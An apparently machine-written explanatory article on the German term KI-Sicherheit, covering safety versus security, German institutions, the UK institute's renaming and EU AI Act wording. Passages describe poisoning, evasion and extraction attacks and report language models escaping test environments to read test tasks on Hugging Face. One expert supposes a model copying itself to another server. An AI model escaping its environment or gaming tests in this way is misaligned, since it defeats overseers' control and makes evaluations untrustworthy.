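# KI-Sicherheit: one German word for AI safety and AI security

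## What the German word Sicherheit covers

*KI-Sicherheit* combines *KI*, short for *künstliche Intelligenz* (artificial intelligence), with *Sicherheit*, which means both "safety" and "security". German speakers can use the compound to mean preventing AI systems from causing harm, protecting AI systems from attackers, or both. English has separate terms for these, AI safety and AI security respectively, though English speakers disagree about the boundary between them.

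acatech, the German academy of engineering, used two English words to translate the title of *Sicherheit*, an issue of HORIZONTE, its series introducing technical subjects to general readers. The English edition is called *Safety & Security*. The German text uses Sicherheit both in a heading about what it is worth to readers and in the next sentence, about what a reasonable price for it would be. The English edition has "safety" in the heading and "security" in the sentence. In the German edition, acatech also explains that English has two terms where German has one, but the translation omits this remark.

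Besides protection from danger, *Sicherheit* can mean guarantee, certainty, surety or reliability, according to *Declension of German noun Sicherheit with plural and article*, an entry in the online dictionary Verbformen. In *Artikel „sicher“*, an entry in his *Deutsches Wörterbuch* (1860–65), the lexicographer Daniel Sanders sorted the main uses of the adjective *sicher* into free from worry, free from danger and free from doubt, and remarked that they blend into one another. The sense of certainty seldom causes confusion in discussions of AI, because readers don't mistake *Rechtssicherheit* (legal certainty) for a kind of cybersecurity.

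Sanders derived *sicher* from Latin *securus*. The American Heritage Dictionary traces English "security" to the same Latin word, but "safety" to *salvus*, meaning uninjured. Sicherheit is therefore related by origin only to "security", though it covers the meanings of both English words. Sarah Spiekermann lists Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet* as other single words that cover both.

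### Two ways to divide safety from security

English has separate words for safety and security, but writers draw the line between them differently. Some go by whether the harm is intended, others by whether the danger comes from the system or from outside it.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, which preserves the usual goals of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. On this view, a security problem requires an asset (such as a model's weights), a vulnerability and an adversary who wants to exploit it, while a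 safety problem can arise without an adversary.

They defend the intent criterion by pointing out that accidents and attacks require different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To detect accidental corruption, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he receives, and if the two values differ, he knows that something changed on the way. But if an eavesdropper, Eve, is on the line, she can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match, so Bob notices nothing. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have. The damage to the message may be the same in both situations, but Eve, unlike noise, adapts to the defence, so engineers who protect only against accidents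 will fail against opponents.

Some engineers distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm between a system and its surroundings. Safety, as acatech defines it, protects the environment from an object. For example, a circular saw on a building site should work flawlessly so that it does not injure its user. Security protects the object from outside attacks. The engineering paper *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats* also distinguishes security, safety and reliability by how the system interacts with its environment.

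The direction criterion applies to AI with little change. In the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the German standards bodies DIN and DKE say that an AI system has a "direct safety relationship" when its failure directly creates a hazard for humans and the environment. In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer working in AI governance writes that AI safety protects humans from harm by AI, while AI security protects AI from malicious humans.

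In practice people mix the two criteria. For example, acatech defines security in terms of attacks that come from outside and are "intentional, malicious". Mixing the criteria causes no problem as long as both give the same result, as they do for the saw.

### Four cases

They do not always give the same answer for AI. The table applies each criterion to four cases.

| Case | By intent | By direction | Do they agree? |
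|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads a sign | Safety | Safety | Yes |
| A hacker takes over the same car and crashes it | Security | Security for the break-in, safety for the crash | In part |
| A person uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack | Security | Safety | No |
| An AI agent attacks outsiders unprompted | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the target | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the target | Yes, but the answer depends on the point of view |

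The misread sign is a safety problem, because nobody attacked the car and the danger runs from the car to the people on the road. DIN and DKE treated a similar problem under safety in 2022, when they wrote that no procedure could reliably establish whether an object detector would spot a pedestrian in every case. If someone has doctored the sign, the car makes the same mistake and the same people get hurt, but judged by intent this is a security problem, because there is now an adversary.

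The hacked-car episode is entirely a security problem under the intent criterion, because the hacker meant the car to crash. Under the direction criterion, the break-in is a security problem because it runs from the outside world to the car. The crash is a safety problem because it runs from the car to the outside world. Lin and colleagues also call the hijacking a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. This is a natural way to talk, but it relies on who gets hurt, which is a matter of direction, not intent.

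German industrial writers meet the same problem in factories. *Sicherheit 4.0 in der Industrie* (2018), an article in the trade magazine SPS-Magazin, defines functional safety as protecting people from the effects of technology. This includes malfunctions caused by unauthorised interference with a machine's IT components, so an attack can cause a functional safety problem. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German centre for public-sector IT, gives the example of an attack on a steelworks, made public by the federal cybersecurity agency BSI in 2014, in which the attackers came in from outside through IT and affected something that is classically a matter of safety.

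The distinction between safety and security also has legal consequences. *Aspects of safety and security in the emergence of Industrie 4.0*, published in the late 2010s by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, concerns networked machines. As KAN read it, product safety law covered intended use and the user's reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not criminal abuse. On that reading, the law might not require manufacturers to protect anyone against hackers. But lawyers could also treat attacks as a foreseeable condition of the machine's surroundings, like the weather or a power cut, in which case the law would apply. KAN left the question open. The answer determines whether regulators could act against a product that works properly until somebody attacks it.

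The criteria of intent and direction classify the chatbot case differently. By intent it belongs to security, because the user means harm, and Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse for writing malicious code among the security problems of chatbots. But nobody has attacked the chatbot, which works as built. The danger is to whoever the user goes on to attack, so by direction the case belongs to safety.

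Their own formal definition also fits it badly. A user who asks a question and receives a useful answer has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, unless the user first had to trick the model past its filters, which is known as jailbreaking. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a large expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts such cases under safety, which it defines to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues note this with some disapproval.

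In the last case, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by taking actions on its own, breaks into other people's computers although nobody asked it to. For the agent's operator, this is a safety problem on either criterion. Lin and colleagues name only human adversaries (hackers, criminals, states and insiders) and count an AI system's misaligned goals under safety, and the danger runs from the system to its surroundings. But to the owner of the computers under attack, it looks like an ordinary security incident, because the intruder comes from outside and adapts to the defences. The argument from tools supports the owner's view, since an agent that can recompute a checksum defeats it just as Eve does.

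*For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer, classifies harm that an AI system does "unintentionally or intentionally" as a safety question, but it includes under security the task of stopping an autonomous agent from copying its own code out of its environment.

The ambiguity between safety and security arose in other fields before AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews definitions of the two English words and compares their use in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications. It finds inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors, and describes the ambiguity as a serious problem for protecting critical infrastructure. Having two words is therefore only a limited advantage for English. They distinguish the misread sign from the theft of a model's weights, but they don't resolve the case of the chatbot.

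### How German separates the senses

German speakers who need the distinction can make it in several ways, most commonly by using a narrower noun. *Informationssicherheit* (information security) and *Cybersicherheit* (cybersecurity) refer only to security. acatech suggests *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) for the safety of a circular saw. Engineers use *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) for keeping a machine's malfunctions from hurting people. In KAN's factory examples, functional safety stops a machine when someone steps through a light barrier, and information security keeps outsiders from manipulating a robot's program over the network.

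The established compounds cover AI security better than AI safety, and none is a full equivalent of "AI safety". *Informationssicherheit* transfers easily to AI because a model's weights and training data are information. The safety terms come from machines and industrial plants. They fit less well with biased output or a system that pursues goals its developers never intended, both of which Lin and colleagues include in AI safety.

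Another way is to borrow the English words. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a technical specification for control systems, has a German title that begins "Maschinensicherheit - Security-Aspekte in Verbindung mit der funktionalen Sicherheit". The title uses *Sicherheit* for safety both times and borrows only the word "security". Parts of an earlier AI roadmap from DIN and DKE borrow the word "safety" instead. The roadmap's chapter on *Sicherheit* is called "Security/Safety" in English, and its German text refers to *Safety-Funktionen* and *safety-kritisch* uses. German technical writers evidently have no shared rule about what plain *Sicherheit* means.

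A writer can also spell out the meaning. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT explains *Sicherheit* in infrastructure as protection against outside attacks and as the safe functioning of complex structures, but still adds "Security" and "Safety" in brackets after the two phrases. Headlines and office names are usually too short for such an explanation.

*KI-Sicherheit* narrows *Sicherheit* to AI but does not specify whether AI is the thing protected or the source of danger. In a German compound, the last part carries the basic meaning and the first part qualifies it, but the relation between them is unstated. *Informationssicherheit* is protection for information, while *Maschinensicherheit* is protection from machines. Sanders recorded the same variation in compounds with the adjective *sicher*. A *diebssicher* cupboard is proof against thieves, whereas someone *siegessicher* is certain of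 victory. Readers rarely misunderstand such words because they know that people lock cupboards to keep thieves out.

*KI-Sicherheit* can follow the pattern of *Informationssicherheit* (information security), with AI as the thing to protect, or *Maschinensicherheit* (machine safety), with AI as the source of danger. Both readings are good German, and general knowledge doesn't settle which one is meant, because an AI system is worth stealing or sabotaging and can also hurt people. The English terms "AI safety" and "AI security" also leave the relation between the nouns unstated, but the second noun hints at it.

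A German writer has to supply that hint separately. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition of an international technical report on functional safety and AI systems, has the title "Künstliche Intelligenz - Funktionale Sicherheit und KI-Systeme", in which the adjective *funktional* shows which sense of *Sicherheit* the report covers. The title does not use the compound *KI-Sicherheit*.

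## Who means what by KI-Sicherheit

German speakers use *KI-Sicherheit*, or just *Sicherheit* when discussing AI, for at least four things: information security, machine safety, the prevention of catastrophes, and the everyday protection of people who use AI tools. The best clue to which one a speaker means is usually their job.

### Information security

Among public bodies, the BSI is the main representative of the information-security reading. The BSI Act, as reproduced in LexMea's *BSIG 2025*, makes it "die zentrale Stelle für Informationssicherheit auf nationaler Ebene" (the central body for information security at national level). Under the government's bill for that act, which the Bundestag published in 2025, the agency collects reports of vulnerabilities, malware and attempted attacks, and warns those affected. It may also search log data from federal networks for both faults and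 attacks. So *Informationssicherheit* can apply without an adversary, but it is about protecting the technology and its data rather than bystanders.

The BSI distinguishes three connections between AI and IT security on its AI page: attackers can target AI systems, attackers can use AI against other systems, and defenders can use AI to improve IT security. In slides from late 2025, BSI official Martin Pasbrig listed the two kinds of attack as "Angriffe auf KI-Systeme" (attacks on AI systems) and "Angriffe mit Hilfe von KI" (attacks with the help of AI). The defensive use adds another possible reading of *KI-Sicherheit*, in which AI provides the protection.

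BSI discussed only cybersecurity risks when it advised parliament on the German law that implements the EU AI Act. Its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), dated 23 March, welcomes the plan to treat cybersecurity as "das Fundament für eine vertrauenswürdige und menschenzentrierte KI" (the foundation for trustworthy and human-centred AI). BSI would report suspected weaknesses in high-risk AI systems and work out test requirements with the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The statement never mentions loss of control or uses the compound *KI-Sicherheit*. It does use *Sicherheit* in three senses within two pages: *Rechtssicherheit* (legal certainty), *IT-Sicherheit* (IT security), and *sicherheitskritisch* (safety-critical) for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

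The BSI goes beyond security in places, mostly where cars are involved. The agency writes on its AI page that traffic-sign recognition has to work in bad weather and when the sign or the camera is dirty, conditions that can arise without an attacker. Since 2019 it has worked on requirements for AI in transport with the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies, known as TÜV. Its AI centre, which opened the same year, also deals with explainability, fairness and non-discrimination. In the English version of the page, autonomous driving is a "safety-relevant" field in the first paragraph and cars are a "security-critical" area further down, probably because a translator was working from the same German prefix, *sicherheits-*, both times. The BSI does not discuss on the page what would happen if people could no longer stop an AI system.

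Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, uses the term *KI-Sicherheit* in its 2025 guide for companies, *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit*. The chapter on information security has a section called "Grundlagen der KI-Sicherheit" (foundations of *KI-Sicherheit*). Just before that section, Bitkom says it will explain the foundations of the "IT-Sicherheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen" (IT security of AI models and systems), so it evidently treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

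The guide is mainly about three attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by relabelling pictures of birds as cats. In model evasion, the attacker adds a small disturbance to an input so that the trained model misreads it. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs the model or its training data, for example by sending enough queries to build a copy from the answers. Bitkom considers such attacks rare so far. It cites a survey of 139 industrial users, of whom about 17% reported attempts to deceive or get around their AI systems, and it describes five of these cases as evasion or poisoning.

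Bitkom uses the English word "Safety" for the other sense of *Sicherheit*, though not very reliably. Its example of a *Safety-Anwendung* (safety application) is a door that uses face recognition to decide who may enter the building, which most English speakers would call security. The guide mentions prejudice and invented facts as general risks of language models, but its protective measures are mostly meant to keep attackers out.

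By December 2025 Bitkom was covering more than attacks. Much of its *Security of AI Agents* (2025), a German paper with an English title, is again about attacks, but Bitkom also warns of agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, or that persuade another agent to open a protected area. It classes unintended harm to people, society and the environment as "s-risks", short for "suffering risks". Researchers normally use that term for suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas Bitkom's examples come from customer service and human resources.

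The term's wider use has a practical reason. Bitkom recommends giving an agent only the access rights its task requires. This limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has misunderstood its instructions, so a company's security department does some safety work even if it doesn't call it that.

### Machines and products

Occupational-safety engineers think first about the person who might get hurt. Schneider and Steimers (2023) point out in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* that machine control systems can endanger "die Sicherheit und Gesundheit eines Menschen" (a person's safety and health). Schneider works at the research institute of the German statutory accident insurers, which has an interest in reducing accidents.

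Schneider and Steimers worry about AI in changing surroundings. Engineers use AI where the task or the environment is too complex for conventional technology. Once they have trained and installed a model, however, it no longer adapts, so a machine that works outdoors may meet weather or seasons that the model cannot handle. A model that kept learning could in theory adapt, but it has no adequate way to check itself and may get worse. Schneider and Steimers therefore want developers to specify the task and the environment as exactly as possible, and they demand that a fault never cause an *unsicherer Ausfall* (unsafe failure).

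The engineers Schneider and Steimers name eight sources of risk in their article, among them hardware faults, immature technology, unfairness and attacks, which they list under the English word "Security". An attack matters to them because it could make a machine dangerous. The theft of a model, which Bitkom describes as a threat to the basis of a company's business, would matter to them only if somebody could get hurt as a result. Control of AI is also on the list, but it refers to how far people can still supervise a particular system and intervene in it, not to AI in general escaping human control. Schneider and Steimers use *vertrauenswürdige KI* (trustworthy AI) as their umbrella term and never use the compound *KI-Sicherheit*.

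The same outlook is common in transport, the main field of an institute described in *Research & development*, a web page of the German aerospace centre (DLR). It also appears in the debate about language models. At a press briefing in August 2026, recorded in Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, drew a comparison with a TÜV crash test in which the car drives through the wall and hits a spectator. He said people would ask whether the precautions at the test site had been adequate, and nobody would marvel at how capable the car was.

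### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Kersting was talking about language models that had recently broken out of their test environments. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, drew a different lesson from the same incidents. According to Geiping, models had got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to read the tasks of a test they were supposed to solve. Models from half a year earlier could not have worked on such a problem for long enough to succeed. In his view, better precautions are necessary, but the models' growing abilities are also part of the problem.

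The moderator asked Geiping what *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control) would look like. He answered that people might literally lose a model. A model with access to the internet and to the server it ran on could copy itself to a rented computer elsewhere. Geiping called this hypothetical and said, according to the machine-made transcript, "noch haben wir kein Modell verloren" (we haven't lost a model yet). But he thought it was a real question for the following year.

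Germans in this field use a German word for the outcome they fear, but the English word "Alignment" for a remedy. Geiping and the moderator both used it, and Geiping meant training a model to carry out requests in the way people intend. The name of the field often stays in English too. idw, a German science news service, carried a release that calls the international expert report "der AI Safety Report" in German sentences. A group in Berlin invited people to the *Berlin AI Safety Meetup April 2025* (2025) and listed alignment, policy and advocacy as parts of "AI Safety".

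In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht (2025) of the KIRA Center, a think tank, write that vital interests of the population are at stake "beim Thema KI-Sicherheit" (on the subject of *KI-Sicherheit*). They use *KI-Sicherheit*, "AI Safety" and "AI Security" without defining any of them. They want a state institute to work on trends in the most capable models and threats to national security, but not on the general social consequences of AI. They never write *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control), so a reader might think they are concerned only with hostile states and criminals. In the German debate, *KI-Sicherheit* in the sense of large-scale danger can cover hostile use of a powerful model, danger from the model itself, or both, but it excludes most of a factory inspector's work.

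Some critics distrust the whole label. In *Über "KI" sprechen*, Steinbrueck (2026), who studied AI in Amsterdam and co-founded a website about AI myths, objects to people who act "unter dem Branding von 'AI safety'" (under the branding of "AI safety") while pursuing quite different interests. When people use *KI* for everything from spam filters to chatbots, she writes, AI starts to look like a single unstoppable force of nature. This makes the industry's decisions seem less political and leaves the public feeling helpless, and therefore receptive to anyone who promises to control AI. She keeps "AI safety" in English, as the name of a brand, but uses *IT-Sicherheit*, evidently in earnest, when she describes the dangers of AI agents.

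Others also ask about interests. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal political foundation, wants more openness about who funds research on existential risks and who advises politicians. Kersting reminded journalists that companies preparing to go public want to make money, though he did not want to assume this was always a factor. He also objected when Geiping spoke of the "motivation" of models, because the word suggests they have interests of their own.

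Geiping replied that the choice of word was largely semantic. A model can treat breaking into a server as a step towards solving its task, whether or not anyone calls that a motive. Fox and Leicht instead argue that the state needs its own experts, rather than relying on what other governments choose to share, because the public has so much at stake. Some researchers also look beyond distant disasters. Participants in a workshop on AI risk and safety at Bielefeld's Zentrum für interdisziplinäre Forschung, an interdisciplinary research centre, discussed the neglect of risks to marginalised groups, among other topics.

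These replies make it hard to dismiss the field as marketing, but they don't fully answer the complaint about interests. A company can profit from describing its models as dangerously capable even if they really can break out of a test environment. But Steinbrueck does not say in that passage which actors she means or what their real aims are, so her charge is hard to check against any of them. It is more convincing as a warning about vague language than as evidence about the people who use it.

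### Everyday protection of users

At the same press briefing, Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, asked "Was bedeutet Sicherheit?" (What does *Sicherheit* mean?). She mentioned classical IT security, as well as made-up facts and misleading advice. She said the answer depends on who uses the model and for what. She could train a model that was useful for her own daily work, but she asked whether it would also be *sicher* for a child. She added that filters can make a model very *sicher* and still fail people, because her research group has found that filters wrongly block some groups and languages disproportionately often.

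Experience AI, a school programme by the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind, has a unit called *KI-Sicherheit* for pupils aged 11 to 14. According to its German page, the unit gives pupils the knowledge and skills to deal responsibly and safely with the challenges of AI ("verantwortungsvollen und sicheren Umgang"). One lesson covers which personal data people share with AI applications and how to protect it. Another covers telling facts from misinformation, and a third covers using generative AI responsibly and what to expect from its developers. The German summary also mentions deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, videos or recordings.

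In this unit, users do much to protect themselves by keeping data private and checking claims. The outline does not mention stolen model weights, robot accidents or loss of control. The English text on the same page calls the subject "AI safety", so this broad meaning does not come from the German word. Teachers who know the phrase "online safety" will probably find it natural, but someone from the Berlin meetup might expect quite a different lesson.

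### One sentence, four budgets

Suppose a minister announces, "Deutschland muss mehr in KI-Sicherheit investieren" (Germany must invest more in *KI-Sicherheit*). Nobody in these groups would object, but each group would expect the money to go to different people.

A cybersecurity official would think of more staff at the BSI, tests that simulate attacks on companies' AI systems, and research on new defences. Some of the money might go through the Cyberagentur (2025), a federal agency that funds high-risk research and shapes its research questions early to fit the needs of the BSI, the police and the armed forces. This would benefit the authorities and companies whose systems attackers want to break into.

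An occupational-safety engineer would spend the money on test rigs, on inspectors who understand machine learning, and on experts with time to sit on standards committees. The money would go to the accident insurers' institute and the TÜV organisations, and would protect people who work beside robots or cross the road in front of self-driving cars.

Fox and Leicht want the state to hire researchers to study the most capable models and advise the government. They want it to offer competitive conditions because such researchers are expensive. For comparison, they cite the British institute's expected budget of about 60 million euros a year. The work is meant to benefit the whole population, so no particular group would notice if the money never came.

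A teacher would ask for training and classroom materials. Experience AI lists the lessons in its German unit as available in English, so some of the initial funding might go to translation.

The minister could keep the promise by spending the whole sum on just one of these, such as protecting company networks, and nothing on Geiping's field, the factory inspectors or the schools.

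## Translating names and laws: from AI Safety Summit to the EU AI Act

In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. People writing about it in German have to decide how to handle the word "Safety". They can use the German compound *KI-Sicherheitsgipfel*, keep the English name, or spell out both English words, safety and security, to show what *Sicherheit* means. They face the same choice with the British institute that tests the most capable AI models and with the International AI Safety Report.

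### What each rendering loses

The German compound is short, and readers need no English to understand it. Fox and Leicht use *KI-Sicherheitsinstitute* for the foreign institutes they want Germany to imitate. They also write that Germany, nine other countries and the EU recommended *Institute für KI-Sicherheit* in a joint declaration in 2024. The declaration's English title refers to "AI Safety Science", but anyone translating the German phrase back into English would have to guess whether the original word was "safety" or "security".

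Translating "AI Safety" as "KI-Sicherheit" in the name of the International AI Safety Report would lose little. In *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists risks covered by the report, including malfunctions, criminal use of deepfakes, cyberattacks, and doctors who became worse at detecting tumours after using AI assistance. "Sicherheit" means both safety and security, so it suits this range at least as well as "safety" does.

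Keeping the English name identifies the institution exactly and makes it easy to look up. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen does this in its German release *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses "International AI Safety Report" and "UK AI Security Institute" within German sentences and describes one of the institute's researchers as an expert in "AI Safety und Alignment". The release preserves the difference between "safety" and "security" but does not explain it, so a reader with little English may not notice it. For the summit, the institute writes "Bletchley Summit 2023", which avoids the problem by leaving out "AI Safety".

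Using both English words works best when the writer means both. Fox and Leicht write that many countries have seen the need for "AI Safety oder Security Institute", which is accurate for a group of institutes with different names. But describing the Bletchley meeting as a summit on "Safety und Security" would be misleading, because its hosts put only "Safety" in its name. Using both words also takes up too much space for most headlines.

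### The British renaming

Having one German word for both "safety" and "security" matters mainly when an English name changes from one to the other. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He did so at the Munich Security Conference, whose German name is the *Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz*.

The UK government explained the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It said the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of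 speech.

Kyle (2025) repeated the reason ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

Most of the government's examples resemble the chatbot user who plans a cyberattack. They are security problems if classified by intent, which fits the new name, but safety problems if classified by the direction of harm, which fits the old one.

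It is debatable how much changed apart from the name. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In his letter, Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so the institute had not dropped what most people call AI safety. But the criminal misuse team was new, and the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work.

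English-language journalists treated the change from *safety* to *security* as news. Meyer (2025), writing in *Fortune* under a headline that began *U.K. drops AI safety focus*, called it a significant change in the government's approach. But he also wrote that the institute was founded to tackle dangers such as AI-made weapons and a loss of human control, both of which remained on Kyle's list. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, which would suit either name.

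*KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* is a correct German translation of both the institute's old name and its new one, so a translator who uses it for both hides the renaming. A German version of Meyer's headline would be even more misleading. "Großbritannien gibt Fokus auf KI-Sicherheit auf" (Britain gives up its focus on *KI-Sicherheit*) would suggest that the government had lost interest in security as well as safety, on the day it announced a new security team.

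Fox and Leicht avoided this by quoting the English names. They reported the renaming in *Tagesspiegel Background*, a German policy briefing, on 17 March 2025, and the Bundestag's lobby register holds a copy of their article. They call the British body the "AI Security Institute" and explain in brackets that it was founded as the "AI Safety Institute" and renamed in February. They don't say why it was renamed or how the two names differ in meaning. In the next paragraph they propose a German "KI-Sicherheits-Institut", a name that could correspond to either British one.

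They also write "Aisi", like an ordinary German noun. The abbreviation hides the English change from "safety" to "security", since both words begin with the same letter. For the new French institute, whose name contains *sécurité*, they use *Sicherheitsinstitut*. One German noun therefore stands for three foreign words in a short article. Their argument still holds because they list the institute's tasks, which readers could not work out from the name alone.

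### A German institute with two English nouns

The German aerospace centre, DLR, has the opposite problem in naming one of its institutes, which it calls the *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* on its German website. An English name with only "safety" or only "security" would leave out part of the institute's work, so DLR uses both. In *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, it explains "safe" as flawless and reliable in operation, and "secure" as protected from external attacks.

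Each noun corresponds to one of the institute's two sites. When DLR officially opened the institute in 2022, it announced in *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022) that the Ulm site would focus on AI safety and the Sankt Augustin site on AI security. It planned for up to 75 employees in Ulm and 45 in Sankt Augustin. Researchers in Ulm would study, for example, how automated vehicles perceive their surroundings, and those in Sankt Augustin how to let others use sensitive data while protecting it.

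DLR doesn't use this translation consistently. In the 2022 announcement, the chair of its executive board wants AI to be "operationally secure and safe from attack", which reverses DLR's own definitions of "safe" and "secure". One of the institute's departments is called *Sicherheitskritische Dateninfrastrukturen* in German and "Safety-critical Data Infrastructure" in English, although DLR describes its subject as secure data exchange and robust AI applications. "Security-critical" would be a better fit for at least the work on data exchange.

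The job advertisements vary even more. *Research Associate (f/m/x)*, as reposted on a jobs website, uses the name "Institute for AI Security", while *Researcher (m/f/x) innovative AI and Security 1* uses "Institute for AI Safety". Both posts are at least partly based in Ulm. An applicant who had seen only the English versions might think that DLR ran three institutes. The names probably differ because different people, or different translation programs, worked from the same German name.

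### The wording of EU law

Legal translators have less freedom than people who write job advertisements, because the German and English texts of an EU law have equal legal force. The German text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes safety from security in most places, using compounds and context.

The German for "safety component" is *Sicherheitsbauteil*, which on its own could also suggest a firewall. The German text of the AI Act defines it as a part of a product or AI system that performs a *Sicherheitsfunktion* (safety function), or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The second half of this definition depends on who or what is endangered and doesn't mention an adversary, so it is close to the engineers' direction criterion.

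The term matters to companies because it helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. In the recitals of the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amends the Act, EU lawmakers conceded that the definition was not precise enough for companies to apply and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the text the EU published on 24 July 2026, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used only to make a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

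English readers had the same difficulty, so the German noun did not cause it. The original Act did not define "safety function" in either language. The lawmakers solved the problem by specifying the component's purpose, and they kept the word *Sicherheitsbauteil*.

"Cybersecurity" is easier to translate, because German has an equally clear word, *Cybersicherheit*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) gives the heading of Article 15 as "Genauigkeit, Robustheit und Cybersicherheit" (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) in a consolidated German draft of the AI Act. The European Union uses the same word in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements.

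Where the AI Act uses *Sicherheit* on its own, the surrounding words usually make the meaning clear. Article 1, as reproduced in the Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025), provides for a high level of protection for "Gesundheit, Sicherheit" and fundamental rights. Most readers will take *Sicherheit* to mean safety here because it follows *Gesundheit* (health). In the definition of systemic risk, the English has "safety, public security" and the German has "die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit". The German repeats the noun, but *öffentliche Sicherheit* is an established term for what the police protect, and the Act uses it in that sense when it defines law enforcement authorities.

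The meaning of the adjective *sicher* depends even more on context. According to a recital of the AI Act, AI systems in products must be *sicher* even if they are not high-risk, with the EU's product safety regulation as a backstop. In the Cyber Resilience Act, *sichere Produkte* are products with fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The English texts use "safe" in the first case and "secure" in the second.

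In at least one clause of the AI Act, there is little context to show whether *Sicherheit* means safety or security. The Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for "medical or safety reasons" in the English text and "aus medizinischen Gründen oder Sicherheitsgründen" in the German. A shop owner who wanted to use such a system to find nervous employees who might be stealing could argue that preventing theft is a *Sicherheitsgrund*, because the word also means "security reason". The English wording supports this argument much less. A court would probably compare the language versions before deciding, but a shop owner might read only the German.

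The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be harder to translate than the Act because one of its chapters is called "Safety and Security". The European Commission announced the final version in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) and described it as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reproduces the chapter as *Safety & Security Chapter* and notes that the code is officially published only in English. The institute offers AI translations and asks readers to report mistakes.

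A German version of the code could not simply translate both "safety" and "security" as *Sicherheit*. The code requires a company that finds its model's risks unacceptable to adopt "safety and/or security mitigations", and it sets out the two kinds in separate commitments. "Sicherheits- und/oder Sicherheitsmaßnahmen" would be nonsense, so the translator would have to describe each kind or borrow the English words.

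The lack of an official translation probably causes little trouble for the companies concerned. The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected its obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. The lack of a translation affects German-language commentators more. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, keeps the English "Safety and Security" in its German summary of the third draft. Bitkom praises the final code for concentrating more on results in "Fragen der Sicherheit" (questions of *Sicherheit*), so readers can't tell whether it is praising the safety measures, the security measures or both.

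### A procedure for translators

Translators can settle most cases by asking what needs protection, what it needs protection from, and whether there is an adversary. The table lists terms for the common answers.

| What needs protection? | From what? | Adversary? | German term | English term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system and its data | Theft or manipulation | Yes | *Informationssicherheit*, *Cybersicherheit* | AI security |
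| People near a machine | Malfunction | No | *funktionale Sicherheit* | functional safety |
| People in general | An AI system's errors or unintended behaviour | No human one | *Schutz vor Schäden durch KI* | AI safety |
| People in general | Other people who misuse AI | Yes | *Schutz vor KI-Missbrauch* | protection against AI misuse |
| Several of these | Several of these | Sometimes | *KI-Sicherheit*, with an explanation | AI safety and security |

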